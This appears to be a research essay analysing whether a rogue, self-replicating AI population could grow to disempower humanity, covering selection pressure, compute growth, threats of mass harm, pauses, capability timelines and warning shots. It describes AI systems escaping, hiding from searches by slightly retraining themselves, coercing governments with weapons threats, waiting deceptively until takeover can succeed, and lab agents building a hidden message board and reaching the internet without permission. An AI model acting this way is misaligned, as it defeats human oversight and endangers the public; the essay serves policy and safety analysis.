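One of his examples is a company that tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better. Other companies will then copy it, which spreads selfish AIs even if nobody wants them.

The sceptic in the 2024 thread called this a fairly weak argument, partly because evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed that evolution is slower, but said he was also counting on open-source developers to improve the AIs. His argument therefore depends heavily on published models and much less on natural selection.

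Hendrycks answers the point about speed by counting generations instead of years. AIs might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. That rate may be possible for AIs with good hardware, but it is far too fast for copies on television boxes. If each new copy takes 28 hours to set up, Anthropic's lowest estimate for the small model it studied, there would be about 310 generations a year, or 25,000 in 80 years. Even after that many generations, exact copies would not have evolved because, as Hintze pointed out, they do not differ.

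Selection may also not favour takeover. Hendrycks is mainly describing AIs that companies choose to use, so customers and competitors do the selecting. In a rogue population, much of the selection would come from people hunting the copies, who would remove the conspicuous ones first. Copies that stayed quiet and took few resources would leave more descendants than copies that used their computing power to attempt a takeover.

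Identical copies of an AI with a shared aim might work together, and one could sacrifice itself for the rest. But once the copies differed enough for natural selection to act on them, they might also have different aims and start competing. Natural selection could make a rogue population much harder to find without making it capable of a joint campaign against humanity. That would still be bad, because the population would have longer to try other ways of gaining power.

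### Falling behind while growing stronger

A rogue AI population could become more dangerous even as its share of the world's AI computing power shrinks. In an invented example, the population starts with 0.1% of that computing power. Its hardware doubles every year, while the world's triples. Everyone's algorithms, including the rogue population's, become three times as efficient every year, so the same chips do more useful work.

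| | Start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue population's hardware | 1 | 8 |
| World's hardware | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| Rogue population's share | 0.1% | about 0.03% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1 | 27 |
| Rogue population's effective computing power | 1 | 216 |
| World's effective computing power | 1,000 | 729,000 |

The population's share has fallen by about 70%, but its effective computing power has risen 216-fold. Both figures matter, for different kinds of threat.

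In an open contest with defenders, the share matters more. A hacker has to beat the security people have now, not the security they had three years ago, a point Carlsmith makes about misaligned AIs. The same applies to fighting a war, competing for customers or outbidding other users for chips. In the example, the rogue population would be worse placed to do any of these after three years than at the start, unless the defenders failed to use the resources they had.

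Designing a weapon depends much more on absolute strength than on relative strength, because a pathogen does not become harder to design when governments buy more chips. If the design takes 100 times the effective computing power the population started with, the population will reach that level during its third year, even though its share is shrinking. It would also need somebody to do the laboratory work, but better models could help with that too.

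Even here, the defenders have one advantage, because they reach each level of effective computing power first. At the rates in the example, the rogue population would need nearly four years to reach the level that the whole world had at the start. After three years, it would be about 3.7 years behind the world, if the world had been growing at the same rate before the start. This lead would help a lot if governments used it to look for the weapons that AI makes possible and to prepare vaccines, better monitoring and stricter controls on laboratory supplies, but very little otherwise.

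The damage a weapon does depends partly on how strong the rogue AI population is relative to humanity, even if designing the weapon does not. A weapon that killed many people would not by itself give the AIs control over the survivors or the ability to manage without them.

### Threatening mass harm

An AI population too weak to win a war might threaten to kill a great many people unless governments gave it chips, money or legal protection. It would not have to hate anyone to do this, since, as Carlsmith notes, threats could be useful to an AI when people were in its way.

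Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows where to strike back. A dispersed AI may have no "return address", as Carlsmith puts it. It could also keep backup copies, and a pathogen would not infect it. Governments would have fewer ways to deter such an AI than to deter a hostile state.

A rogue AI population that threatened to use a weapon would first have to convince people that it had one. A demonstration would do that, but it would also give governments a reason to cooperate with each other and take measures they would normally reject, such as shutting down networks. If the population had survived because it was too much trouble to remove, it would lose that protection. Carrying out the threat might also destroy the population, because the copies would still depend on people to run the power stations. That risk would not deter an AI that did not care about surviving, and governments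 might not be able to tell whether they were dealing with one.

Governments might also give in. If they handed over a few data centres to prevent a pandemic, the AI population could run more copies and would perhaps be in a stronger position for its next demand. A threat would most plausibly lead to disempowerment through repeated concessions, with governments continuing to give in while the population built up what it needed to keep control permanently. But governments could also use the time gained by each concession to prepare defences and search for the copies, so a threat that succeeded once might not succeed again.

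### Can defenders copy the attacker?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He describes Jessica Taylor's argument that humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. If humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves the AI with about 1%.

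The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move, which does no harm in such a game, and then use that strategy themselves. In Christiano's version, people can copy whatever strategy works for the AI, and they have far more resources to carry it out.

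If this assumption were right, a rogue population with 0.03% of the world's resources would have little chance of winning. Even if it used each chip 100 times as effectively as everyone else, it would have only about 3% of the world's effective resources. The assumption would have to be badly wrong for such a population to win.

A small rogue AI population might grow strong enough in several ways. Taylor's argument applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but a pandemic can leave everyone worse off. An AI that does not mind a ruined world can make threats that people cannot sensibly copy. People also need food, air and medicine, whereas an AI may need only electricity and working chips. Defenders have to protect thousands of hospitals, while an attacker can choose one to target. Some aims may also be easier to pursue than others. It is easy to train an AI to make more copies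 of itself and check the result, but much harder to train one to improve human life in ways that people would endorse after long reflection.

In a later talk, Carlsmith extended this concern, arguing that even if people solved the technical problem of alignment, good values might lose in the long run to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. A rogue population bent on copying itself would be a fairly pure example. But his worry is about the long-term future, and a small population would have to survive the short term first.

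The assumption also requires people to control the AIs they rely on. If the models that guard a country's networks secretly pursue their own aims, the country does not control 99.97% of the resources in its contest with the rogue population.

### If the defenders' AIs stop cooperating

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model of how a small rogue AI population could grow strong enough to disempower humanity. The model covers the AI systems that companies use to build the next generation of AI, not escaped copies. It splits their work into two pools: cooperative work, which helps people oversee future systems, and uncooperative work, which thorough later audits would identify as misbehaviour and which tends to produce more of the same in successor systems.

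The amount of new uncooperative work is

F_u = (1 − O)(k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u)

Here q_c and q_u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI work, and q_h is the amount of human work relative to AI work. The parameters k_cu and k_hu measure how much AI and human work that was meant to be cooperative accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The parameter k_uu measures how effectively uncooperative systems reproduce their own behaviour, compared with cooperative ones. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AIs have found and fixed.

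The uncooperative share then changes at the rate

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

where F is all new work and γ reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. If uncooperative systems account for a larger share of new work than of existing work, their share grows. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. O changes as well, because cooperative AIs and people improve the monitoring, while uncooperative AIs look for ways around it and more complicated systems create new places for misbehaviour to hide.

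In EleutherAI's central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to building AI as people do. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10% as the beginning of high risk. Halving the leakage from AIs, roughly tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each keep the share below 10%. Of the model's sampled futures, 35% end well.

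These results depend on strong assumptions. EleutherAI holds the leakage rate and government policy constant and treats all observed misbehaviour as able to spread to later systems, which it acknowledges is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. EleutherAI treats Hendrycks's claim that uncooperative AIs spread more effectively as an open question and sets k_uu to 1, so neither pool has an advantage. It bases this choice partly on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

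The equations also suggest why an isolated rogue population would struggle to grow. If a small uncooperative pool receives no leakage and human labour has become negligible, the pool's share grows only if k_uu(1 − O) is greater than 1. If people catch and fix a quarter of its work, it has to reproduce its behaviour at least a third more effectively than the cooperative pool to keep its share. If it is only equally effective (k_uu = 1), its share shrinks. The growth in EleutherAI's central estimate depends on leakage, which in practice means that people keep building uncooperative systems by accident.

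A rogue population could benefit if people accidentally built uncooperative AI systems and those systems chose to help it. They might give it chips, conceal its activity or pass it a company's newest model. The population would gain strength much faster this way than by gathering stray computers, but most of the power would come from systems that people had built and paid for. Those systems might not want help from a few rogue AIs, or share their aims.

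### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith's report breaks the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, two of which separate serious harm from disempowerment. The fourth is that some deployed AIs will seek power in unintended ways with a very large impact, such as more than a trillion dollars of combined damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. According to EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, he gave the fifth premise a probability of 40% if the first four are true.

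Carlsmith thought it somewhat more likely than not that humanity would avoid disempowerment even after AI failures that caused about $1 trillion in damage, roughly a hundred times the $10 billion or so caused by the NotPetya cyberattack. He expected large failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans on some kinds of system. He thought these corrections might fail if AI capabilities rose very quickly, if safe systems could not compete with risky ones, or if misaligned AIs behaved well until they had a good chance of seizing power.

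The 40% estimate covers all deployed AIs that seek power, not just a small rogue population. Many of these AIs would have legitimate access to money, infrastructure and data centres, and the estimate assumes that they have already done enormous damage. A small population scattered across poorly secured computers would start with much less, so its chances should be considerably lower unless it could draw on those other AIs.

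Carlsmith also considered an AI with so many backup copies that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet or wiping out existing computers. People might then have to share power with it or confine it to some limited area. He thought this situation would probably already be dire and doubted that it would be stable, because an AI with long-term aims would keep looking for ways to gain power and keep getting chances to try.

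## Is it too late to act once a rogue AI population cannot be removed?

It would be too late to remove the population, but probably not too late to prevent a catastrophe, unless the AI that escaped was already extremely capable. Most responses would still be possible. A pause in AI development would lose the most effectiveness, because the rogue population would keep developing AI after companies stopped.

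The rogue AI population in this scenario has survived a joint attempt by police and cloud providers to eradicate it, but governments have not yet coordinated across borders or shut down parts of their own networks.

### Which responses are left

| Response | What an unremovable population changes |
|---|---|
| Preventing escape | Too late for the model that escaped, but still possible for every later model |
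| Eradication | Has failed at this level of effort, but might work at a higher one |
| Suppression | Still possible, but has to continue indefinitely |
| Pausing AI development | Still possible, but the population does not pause |
| Hardening society | Still possible, and more urgent |

A developer cannot recall a model that has spread, but its next model, which will probably be more capable, is still in the data centre. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises governments to strengthen security around model parameters, and developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Both would be worth doing even after an escape. If the rogue copies are weak, keeping a stronger model from escaping too may matter more than any action against the copies.

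Protecting parameters would not prevent every kind of escape. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that calls a language model to do the thinking. Such an agent could spread by copying the text files, without stealing a terabyte of parameters. The post compares these agents to computer viruses, which are similarly hard to shut down, and does not present them as a likely threat to humanity's existence. Companies could cut off agents that used their models, but not agents that used an open-weight model on a hijacked machine.

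Eradication might still work if states coordinated or accepted severe damage to their own networks. People could also try to influence a population they could not find. Vermeer's study does not cover attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, but he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. The players in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe wanted to understand the rogue AI's motives so that they could communicate with it. It might be hard to make a deal with a population divided into hundreds of separate cells, though, because no cell could negotiate for the others.

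Governments can start suppressing rogue AIs before they give up on eradicating them. Epiphanie Gedeon, who worked with Segerie on his argument about replication, thinks governments could now require every cloud provider to check its customers' identities, and that this would greatly slow a rogue agent's first steps. The police would also need legal powers. One participant in the 2024 discussion of Segerie's post knew of no law in any country that forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeys the law. A full response would also need either the agreement of dozens of countries or cyber operations inside foreign ones. The participant put the chance that humanity would respond by hunting down every autonomous AI at only about 60%.

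Hardening society means making hospitals, power grids, laboratories and networks more difficult to attack. An unremovable AI population affects this response less than any other, because hardening does not depend on finding copies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from a company or government that misused an obedient one, and even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's existence.

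Hardening infrastructure may not be enough to stop a superintelligence. The post draws on a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence, but stronger networks would not prevent it from persuading people to help it or designing a pathogen. Hardening looks much more promising against a limited population of AIs with roughly human ability, because defenders would only have to stop enough attacks to keep the population from gaining weapons, factories or large numbers of chips.

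Governments could also start strengthening their defences before they knew who or what was attacking them. In the RAND exercise, players who suspected that China was behind the attack wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. It would have been difficult to do both. But whoever was responsible, the players wanted to protect critical infrastructure better, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

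### Segerie's point of no return

Segerie thinks rogue AI passes a point of no return once it can replicate and fully adapt, by which he means hide successfully and resist attempts to shut it down. For example, investigators might search computers for a file with the same digital fingerprint as the escaped model. The AI could evade this search by retraining itself very slightly, which would change the fingerprint.

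In his account, once somebody publishes or leaks a model with these abilities, even an extremely expensive clean-up could fail, because any surviving copy could spread again. He also expects natural selection to eventually push the copies towards a takeover.

He does not expect the first such AIs to kill everyone, but the generation after them terrifies him. He says that loss of control comes well before death. In 2024, he guessed that the point of no return was between six months and five years away. The six months have passed without any AI demonstrating the full set of abilities, and the five years end in 2029.

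Like other arguments for an early deadline, this one is strongest if the AI population is certain to keep growing more capable. But Segerie puts the probability of an irreversible process at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that humanity could recover.

He is also less sure about early versions that can replicate but adapt poorly, which people might be able to stop. His argument does not show that a population of this kind would make it too late to act.

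### A pause that binds only one side

Pausing AI development is one of the most obvious responses to a serious warning, because it gives researchers time to work out how to make AI safe before anybody builds a more dangerous system. A rogue AI population threatens this plan. A pause can be enforced on companies, which have addresses, employees and bank accounts, but a rogue population has no reason to obey and can use the pause to catch up.

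Gedeon argues that if companies were getting close to superintelligence and no rogue agent had escaped, it might not be too late to pause. If an agent had already escaped, she thinks people could do little about it, even if it could adapt only slightly at first. She can also imagine many scenarios in which the rogue population stagnates, so she does not regard catastrophe as certain.

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had warned Wijk about AIs inside companies, said he found rogue replication scary mainly because of its effect on a slowdown. He also pointed out that serious rogue AIs are more likely to exist if misalignment is a big problem. People would most want to pause in that case, so pausing would tend to become a weaker option just when they needed it.

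However, his comment leaves out half of the case against pausing, which is that people who switch off all their AI also switch off the systems that could fight the rogue population. Greenblatt came close to making this point when he suggested that a full defence might require something drastic, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents to take up the resources that rogue ones would use. But he said organisations might be unwilling to do this, and he did not connect it to a pause.

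The AI researcher David Krueger describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and senior people from government, had a clear warning because they saw an AI go rogue in full view. They shut AI down around the world and unplugged all the servers.

The players still lost, because locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI had hidden itself on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people or hacking. Krueger notes that the players had made their position worse by unplugging every AI that might have competed with it.

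The exercise is weak evidence about how likely this outcome is. The players decided they had lost without playing out the AI's victory. The scenario also assumed a superintelligence that could survive on a few computers, although the largest current models need several specialised servers to run a single copy. The exercise does show that a shutdown can come too late if it takes months and the escaped AI is far more capable than the people looking for it, but it doesn't show that unplugging servers would be useless against every rogue AI.

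It also combines two actions that governments could take separately. They could forbid companies from training more capable models while letting them run existing ones, which could keep finding security holes and searching for rogue copies. Even a complete shutdown would not destroy the existing models, since developers could keep copies of the parameters offline and restart the models on clean machines. A measure has to do more damage to the rogue AI than to people's ability to fight it, which is the test Vermeer applies to nuclear pulses. Stopping new training would probably pass this test, but shutting down every AI in the world might not.

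Keeping existing models running is safe only if people can trust them. If the government has ordered the pause because it suspects that all recent models are misaligned, it will be reluctant to put those models in charge of network security. It could use older models that researchers have studied for longer, but they might be too weak to defeat the rogue population. Krueger adds that to keep up with a rogue superintelligence, people might have to let their own AIs act faster than humans can follow, and they could lose control of the future to the systems that were supposed to protect them.

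### How much would a pause still achieve?

A pause might also slow the rogue population considerably, even though nobody could impose it on the population directly. If the pause covered open-source developers, who Segerie expected would do the most to improve the rogue AIs, the population would lose its easiest source of better models. It could still retrain its existing model and write better software around it, but with far fewer chips than the companies use.

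Controls on chips would have a similar double effect. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, addresses the risk that people would keep developing AI in secret in *Mitigating pause failures*. It proposes tracking sales of AI chips, and argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep the chips from uncooperative states. It estimates that non-state groups could not secretly gather the resources to train human-level AI until at least a decade after large companies could.

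The estimate is for people training a model from scratch. A rogue population would already have a trained model, so it might need much less than a decade to become dangerous. But the tracking could expose a rogue AI's front company as well as an illegal laboratory.

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who was the main sceptic in the 2024 discussion, thinks that any world able to pause AI development could also easily restrict rogue AIs. Greenblatt put the probability of this at perhaps 60%, which he thought was too low for people to feel fine about the situation. Both were judging a world that had managed to coordinate. A rogue population would most undermine a pause by one country, or by a few companies that had signed a voluntary agreement. Controls on chips would be much weaker, and foreign developers could still publish better models, which the population could use to gain on those who had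 paused.

### The case that the window stays open

Ngo objected to the strength of Segerie's claims, particularly that humanity was approaching a point of no return and was "screwed" without a treaty to stop such AIs from spreading. Segerie had granted that the population might plateau, that it might be an annoyance that killed some people without threatening humanity's existence, and that the danger might be an indefinite number of years away. Ngo thought this was much too weak a basis for such alarming conclusions.

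Ngo said that if rogue AIs began using millions of dollars' worth of computing power, they would be like a large criminal organisation, and the authorities would have many ways to detect and suppress them. He worries more about the millions of other AIs, some possibly misaligned, to which people would meanwhile be deliberately giving sensitive work.

Another participant complained that this amounts to saying that rogue AIs cannot destroy the world if AI companies do it first. The complaint is fair, since a larger danger elsewhere does not make the rogue population harmless. But the larger danger does affect how much time is left to act. If a company's own system is likely to become capable of disempowering humanity before the rogue population does, the deadline depends on the company's system, and governments that monitored only the rogue copies would miss the earlier threat.

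Ngo also says that researchers first proposed autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, and a convenient one because it roughly tracks other dangers. According to Ngo, Paul Christiano told him privately that he regrets how far people have come to treat it as a threat in itself. This second-hand account is better evidence of Ngo's understanding than of Christiano's exact view. Greenblatt defended a stronger use of the benchmark. He thinks an AI that cannot replicate and adapt probably cannot do much direct damage either, so the ability is a reasonable threshold for bounding danger.

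Ngo replied that an AI's inability to replicate and adapt does rule out most danger, but only because the threshold is so low. Buying computing power takes fairly ordinary skills, while the plausible routes to catastrophe require hacking at or above the level of the best experts. Greenblatt guessed that an AI would need to be a decent but not amazing software engineer to replicate and adapt, and Ngo accepted the correction. Even so, an AI that can keep itself going is still far less capable than one that can defeat humanity. While AIs are between those two levels, people could suppress the rogue population, secure their networks and protect newer models.

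A contributor to a later round of the debate, in 2026, expects rogue agents never to hold more than 1% of the computing power that runs AI, mainly because the owners of valuable chips watch them closely. But if governments prevented companies from deploying their best models, the contributor thinks rogue agents could take over the economy, because nothing strong enough would be defending it. Krueger has the same worry, although the contributor is otherwise quite relaxed about rogue AI.

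Segerie agreed that "approaching a point of no return" and "screwed" without a treaty were a bit too much, but he still thought it fair to speak of a point of no return to loss of control, because a rogue agent might be so hard to stop. He also defended drawing a line at replication. He said that people would need to stop the publication of ever more capable models at some point before AI reached human level, and that replication was one of the last places to do it before progress accelerated.

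This reason for drawing a line early is much easier to defend than the original claim. If a model could replicate, a government can sensibly forbid its release because removing it later would be difficult or impossible, even if the government doesn't expect a catastrophe. A country can likewise keep out an invasive species without expecting it to end agriculture.

### How capable is the AI that escapes?

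Much of this disagreement comes from people imagining different AIs.

| Who | The escaped AI they have in mind | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger | A superintelligence on a few computers | People probably lose, especially if they have switched off their own AI |
| Segerie | An AI that can hide, resist shutdown and adapt | People probably lose control gradually |
| Wijk | An AI of roughly human ability | People may fail to remove it but can limit it |
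| Ngo | An AI of human or slightly superhuman ability | Other misaligned AIs are the greater danger |

Ngo agrees that superintelligences replicating in the wild would be "pretty terrible", and Segerie agrees that early replicators might be too dumb to survive a serious response. They might disagree much less than their general statements suggest about what should happen after the escape of a particular model with known abilities.

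They would still disagree about what the model could become. Gedeon says the argument depends on whether a rogue agent's abilities level off or keep growing, and on how long it would take to get from release to takeover. She says she is very unsure about the first. A weak AI that levels off would leave people a chance to act indefinitely, while one that improves quickly could end that chance within months of escaping, and the two might look the same on the day of the escape.

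This suggests that governments should act before they know whether the AI can improve. Customer checks, searches and takedowns would do the most good in the first weeks after an escape, when the population would be at its smallest and the best unescaped models would have their greatest lead over it, unless the escaped model was the best. If the AI turned out to be unable to improve, the governments would have spent some money and inconvenienced some cloud customers.

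### How long might the window last?

Nobody can calculate the real length of the window, but a simple illustration shows what it depends on. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Suppose that an AI needs to handle tasks of a certain length to become uncontainable, and tasks R times as long to disempower humanity. If the length that AI can handle doubles every D months, the time between the two is

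window = D × log₂(R)

If R is 16, the window lasts for four doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the window about 12 months. The table gives results for other gaps and slower rates.

| Disempowerment needs tasks | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as long | 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
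| **16 times as long** | **4** | **12 months** | **16 months** | **28 months** |
| 64 times as long | 6 | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 256 times as long | 8 | 23 months | 32 months | 56 months |

The four-month column fits the later evidence best. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a figure of roughly four months. Seven months is METR's older estimate for progress since 2019. METR revised its method in March 2026, which cut recent models' scores by up to 20%. It considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it cannot tell how fast the best models are now improving.

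Task length is a poor measure of either capability. If an AI had to be able to complete tasks of one working week to become uncontainable, a 16-fold gap would mean that it had to be able to complete 16-week tasks to disempower humanity. Many people have done 16 weeks of hard work without becoming able to do that. Disempowerment also depends on chips, robots, weapons and positions of trust, and a model's progress in programming does not make these double every four months.

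Survival has no natural task length because it never ends. An AI that had a 50% chance of staying hidden each week would have only a 1 in 16 chance of staying hidden for four weeks. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and nobody is trying to catch the model while it does them. A model could therefore score very well on these tasks and still be easy to catch.

The table also assumes that the rogue population and the companies are equally advanced. If the population instead became unremovable while running a model a year behind the best one, the companies would already be three doublings ahead, at one doubling every four months. They would need only one more to reach the level at which an AI could disempower humanity. A company's system would reach that level in four months, while the population would take 16 months if it kept pace. Most of the window would be gone before the rogue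 AIs became the main danger.

If the companies paused on the day the population could no longer be removed, the four-month deadline would disappear and only the population's own progress would matter. If it kept doubling every four months, it would catch up with the paused models after a year and could disempower humanity four months later. But if having no new models to copy lengthened its doubling time to two years, it would take six years to catch up and eight to reach the dangerous level. If the defenders kept the paused models running, they would have the stronger AI for those six years.

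## Would a lasting but limited rogue AI population serve as a warning?

A lasting rogue AI population would probably persuade governments to secure networks and track AI chips. It would be less likely to persuade them to stop companies from building more capable AI, because people could treat rogue AI as another kind of computer crime. It might even give false comfort, since the rogue AIs that were easiest to catch would be the least competent.

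For a warning to help prevent a catastrophe, four things have to happen:

1. People notice the event.
2. They trace it to AI.
3. They take it as a sign that something worse could follow.
4. They still have the time and the means to respond.

As a warning, a lasting rogue population has a clear advantage over a single incident because it doesn't go away. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, the story made front pages, but the sense of urgency was gone within a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. A rogue population would keep producing new victims, and no company could announce that it had fixed the problem. Researchers could also study seized copies to see how they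 changed over time.

### Noticing it and tracing it to AI

Some rogue copies would have victims who complained, but copies that sat quietly on television boxes might escape notice for years.

An AI company can miss what its own agents are doing, even though it has monitoring systems that the owner of a television box lacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. Their team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon built another one. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into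 Hugging Face, but the company was not monitoring those tests in this way.

Hugging Face recognised fairly quickly that an AI had attacked it. Its announcement on 16 July described an autonomous agent system that had worked from start to finish without a human, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after investigating an alert on its own network, and admitted it publicly the next day.

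A rogue population would have no owner who could check its records and admit what had happened. Investigators who found a model's parameters on a hijacked computer would know that an AI was involved, but might not be able to tell whether a criminal was still instructing it. If the police then arrested someone who had launched a few hundred of the copies, many people would conclude that criminals were the whole problem.

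People might also blame rogue AI for things it had not done. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. If everyone knew that thousands of rogue AIs were at large, people could easily blame them for every such failure, and after enough false alarms they might start to doubt accurate warnings.

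### Convincing people that worse could follow

The AI researcher Peter Barnett thinks that clearly catching a model copying out its own parameters would be an adequate warning. In one of his examples, the model copies them to a place where they shouldn't be, unaware that the company has added another layer of security around that place. In another, staff decode messages in which the model tells a compromised employee how to plant a weakness that would help it escape. Either discovery would show that the model was very capable and misaligned. Barnett doubts that milder evidence, such as a model occasionally writing insecure code, would be enough.

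He adds that this warning might come too late, because a model able to escape in this way might already have caused a catastrophe by other means. A rogue population's value as a warning also depends on how it began. Copies of a model that had broken out of its developer's data centre would be strong evidence of misalignment. But if somebody had downloaded an open-weight model and told it to spread, the population would show only that AI can survive outside human control, not that it pursues aims nobody gave it.

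In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. People who say they are waiting for one haven't committed to any particular evidence that would convince them. Since nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, anyone who wants to carry on as before can take the lack of harm as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

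Gwern expects the early failures of dangerous AI to look amateurish, or even endearing. When "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened to kill users or report them to the police, people found it funny because it could do neither. They made memes about it and set its words to music, while its developers patched the behaviour without fixing anything fundamental. Gwern compares this to how major accidents happen. Small failures at a steel plant cause no harm, and people with good reasons to keep working decide that the failures don't matter. Investigators recognise them as warnings only after the plant explodes.

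People can say beforehand what would change their minds, even though Gwern is right that they can explain away almost any event afterwards. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock ran a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their most important point of disagreement was whether an evaluation group would find an AI that could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that if a group found such an AI, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

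A tenfold increase is a large response to one finding, but most governments would not halt an industry over a 1% risk that they had only just started to believe in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how the same finding would affect other people. It multiplies the odds a person gave before by the strength of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

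For the sceptics, the strength of the finding is about 10. Someone who started at 10% and gave it the same weight would end at about 53%. Two officials could therefore both reason soundly, and one could conclude that catastrophe was more likely than not while the other still thought it very unlikely.

Two more pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would take the sceptics from 1% to about 9% and then to about 51%. But a rogue population would not necessarily provide that evidence just by lasting. After a month of stability, another year of it would keep the population in the news but add little evidence that it could lead to something worse. The sceptics would have more reason to change their minds if the population grew despite efforts to suppress it, or if the copies acquired abilities the original model lacked.

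People might react to a rogue AI population that stayed roughly the same size as they do to spam and malware, which do a great deal of damage but which most people think about only when their own computer is affected. Suppression could make people even less concerned, because the better it worked, the less alarming the remaining copies would look. Tom's Guide quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where AI replicators are "here to stay". That advice is sensible, but people who take it may also find it easier to stop worrying.

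### What visible rogue AIs reveal about hidden ones

In an online debate about whether to expect warning shots, one participant distinguished three kinds of competence that an AI might have:

- competence at taking over the world
- competence at deception
- competence at knowing whether it could currently take over the world

Suppose all three improve gradually, but an AI becomes good at deception and at judging its own chances before it becomes good at takeover. It will avoid trying until it is likely to succeed, so the first attempt people see may succeed. The participant compared this to a mutiny in which the captain may get no warning, because the sailors are clever enough to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

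Another participant agreed that people might never see an AI try and fail to take over the world, but expected plenty of lesser warnings. This participant gave rough probabilities for several kinds, assuming that AI abilities rise without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the underlying problem by the time AIs capable of each kind of damage are doing a lot of work.

| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
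|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

The two participants disagreed mainly about how people would respond to the lesser warnings. The first expected only a moderate increase in caution, while the second expected a major one, at least if people weren't already very careful.

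A lasting rogue population would give people many lesser warnings, but those warnings would come from a biased sample. For example, if half of 10,000 rogue copies were clumsy and half were careful, and investigators found 90% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones, they would have 4,500 clumsy copies and 250 careful ones to study. About 95% of their sample would be clumsy, so they could easily report that rogue AIs are mostly incompetent.

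The most capable misaligned AI might be inside an AI company rather than in the rogue population, and the rogue copies' failures would reveal very little about its abilities.

The visible copies could still help. If they led governments to check who was renting powerful computers, or laboratories to check who was ordering dangerous materials, a hidden AI would face the same checks, even if nobody suspected it existed.

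### Having the time and means to respond

People would not act in response to a rogue AI population that did very little harm, and they might be unable to act if it did too much. If rogue AIs helped cause a severe pandemic, governments and hospitals would be fully occupied with the sick, while data centres kept running and companies could keep developing AI. People might not agree that AI had played a part, just as scientists still have not settled where Covid-19 came from. Even a terrible event does not guarantee that people will prepare for the next one. Covid-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, but countries have done surprisingly little since to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases.

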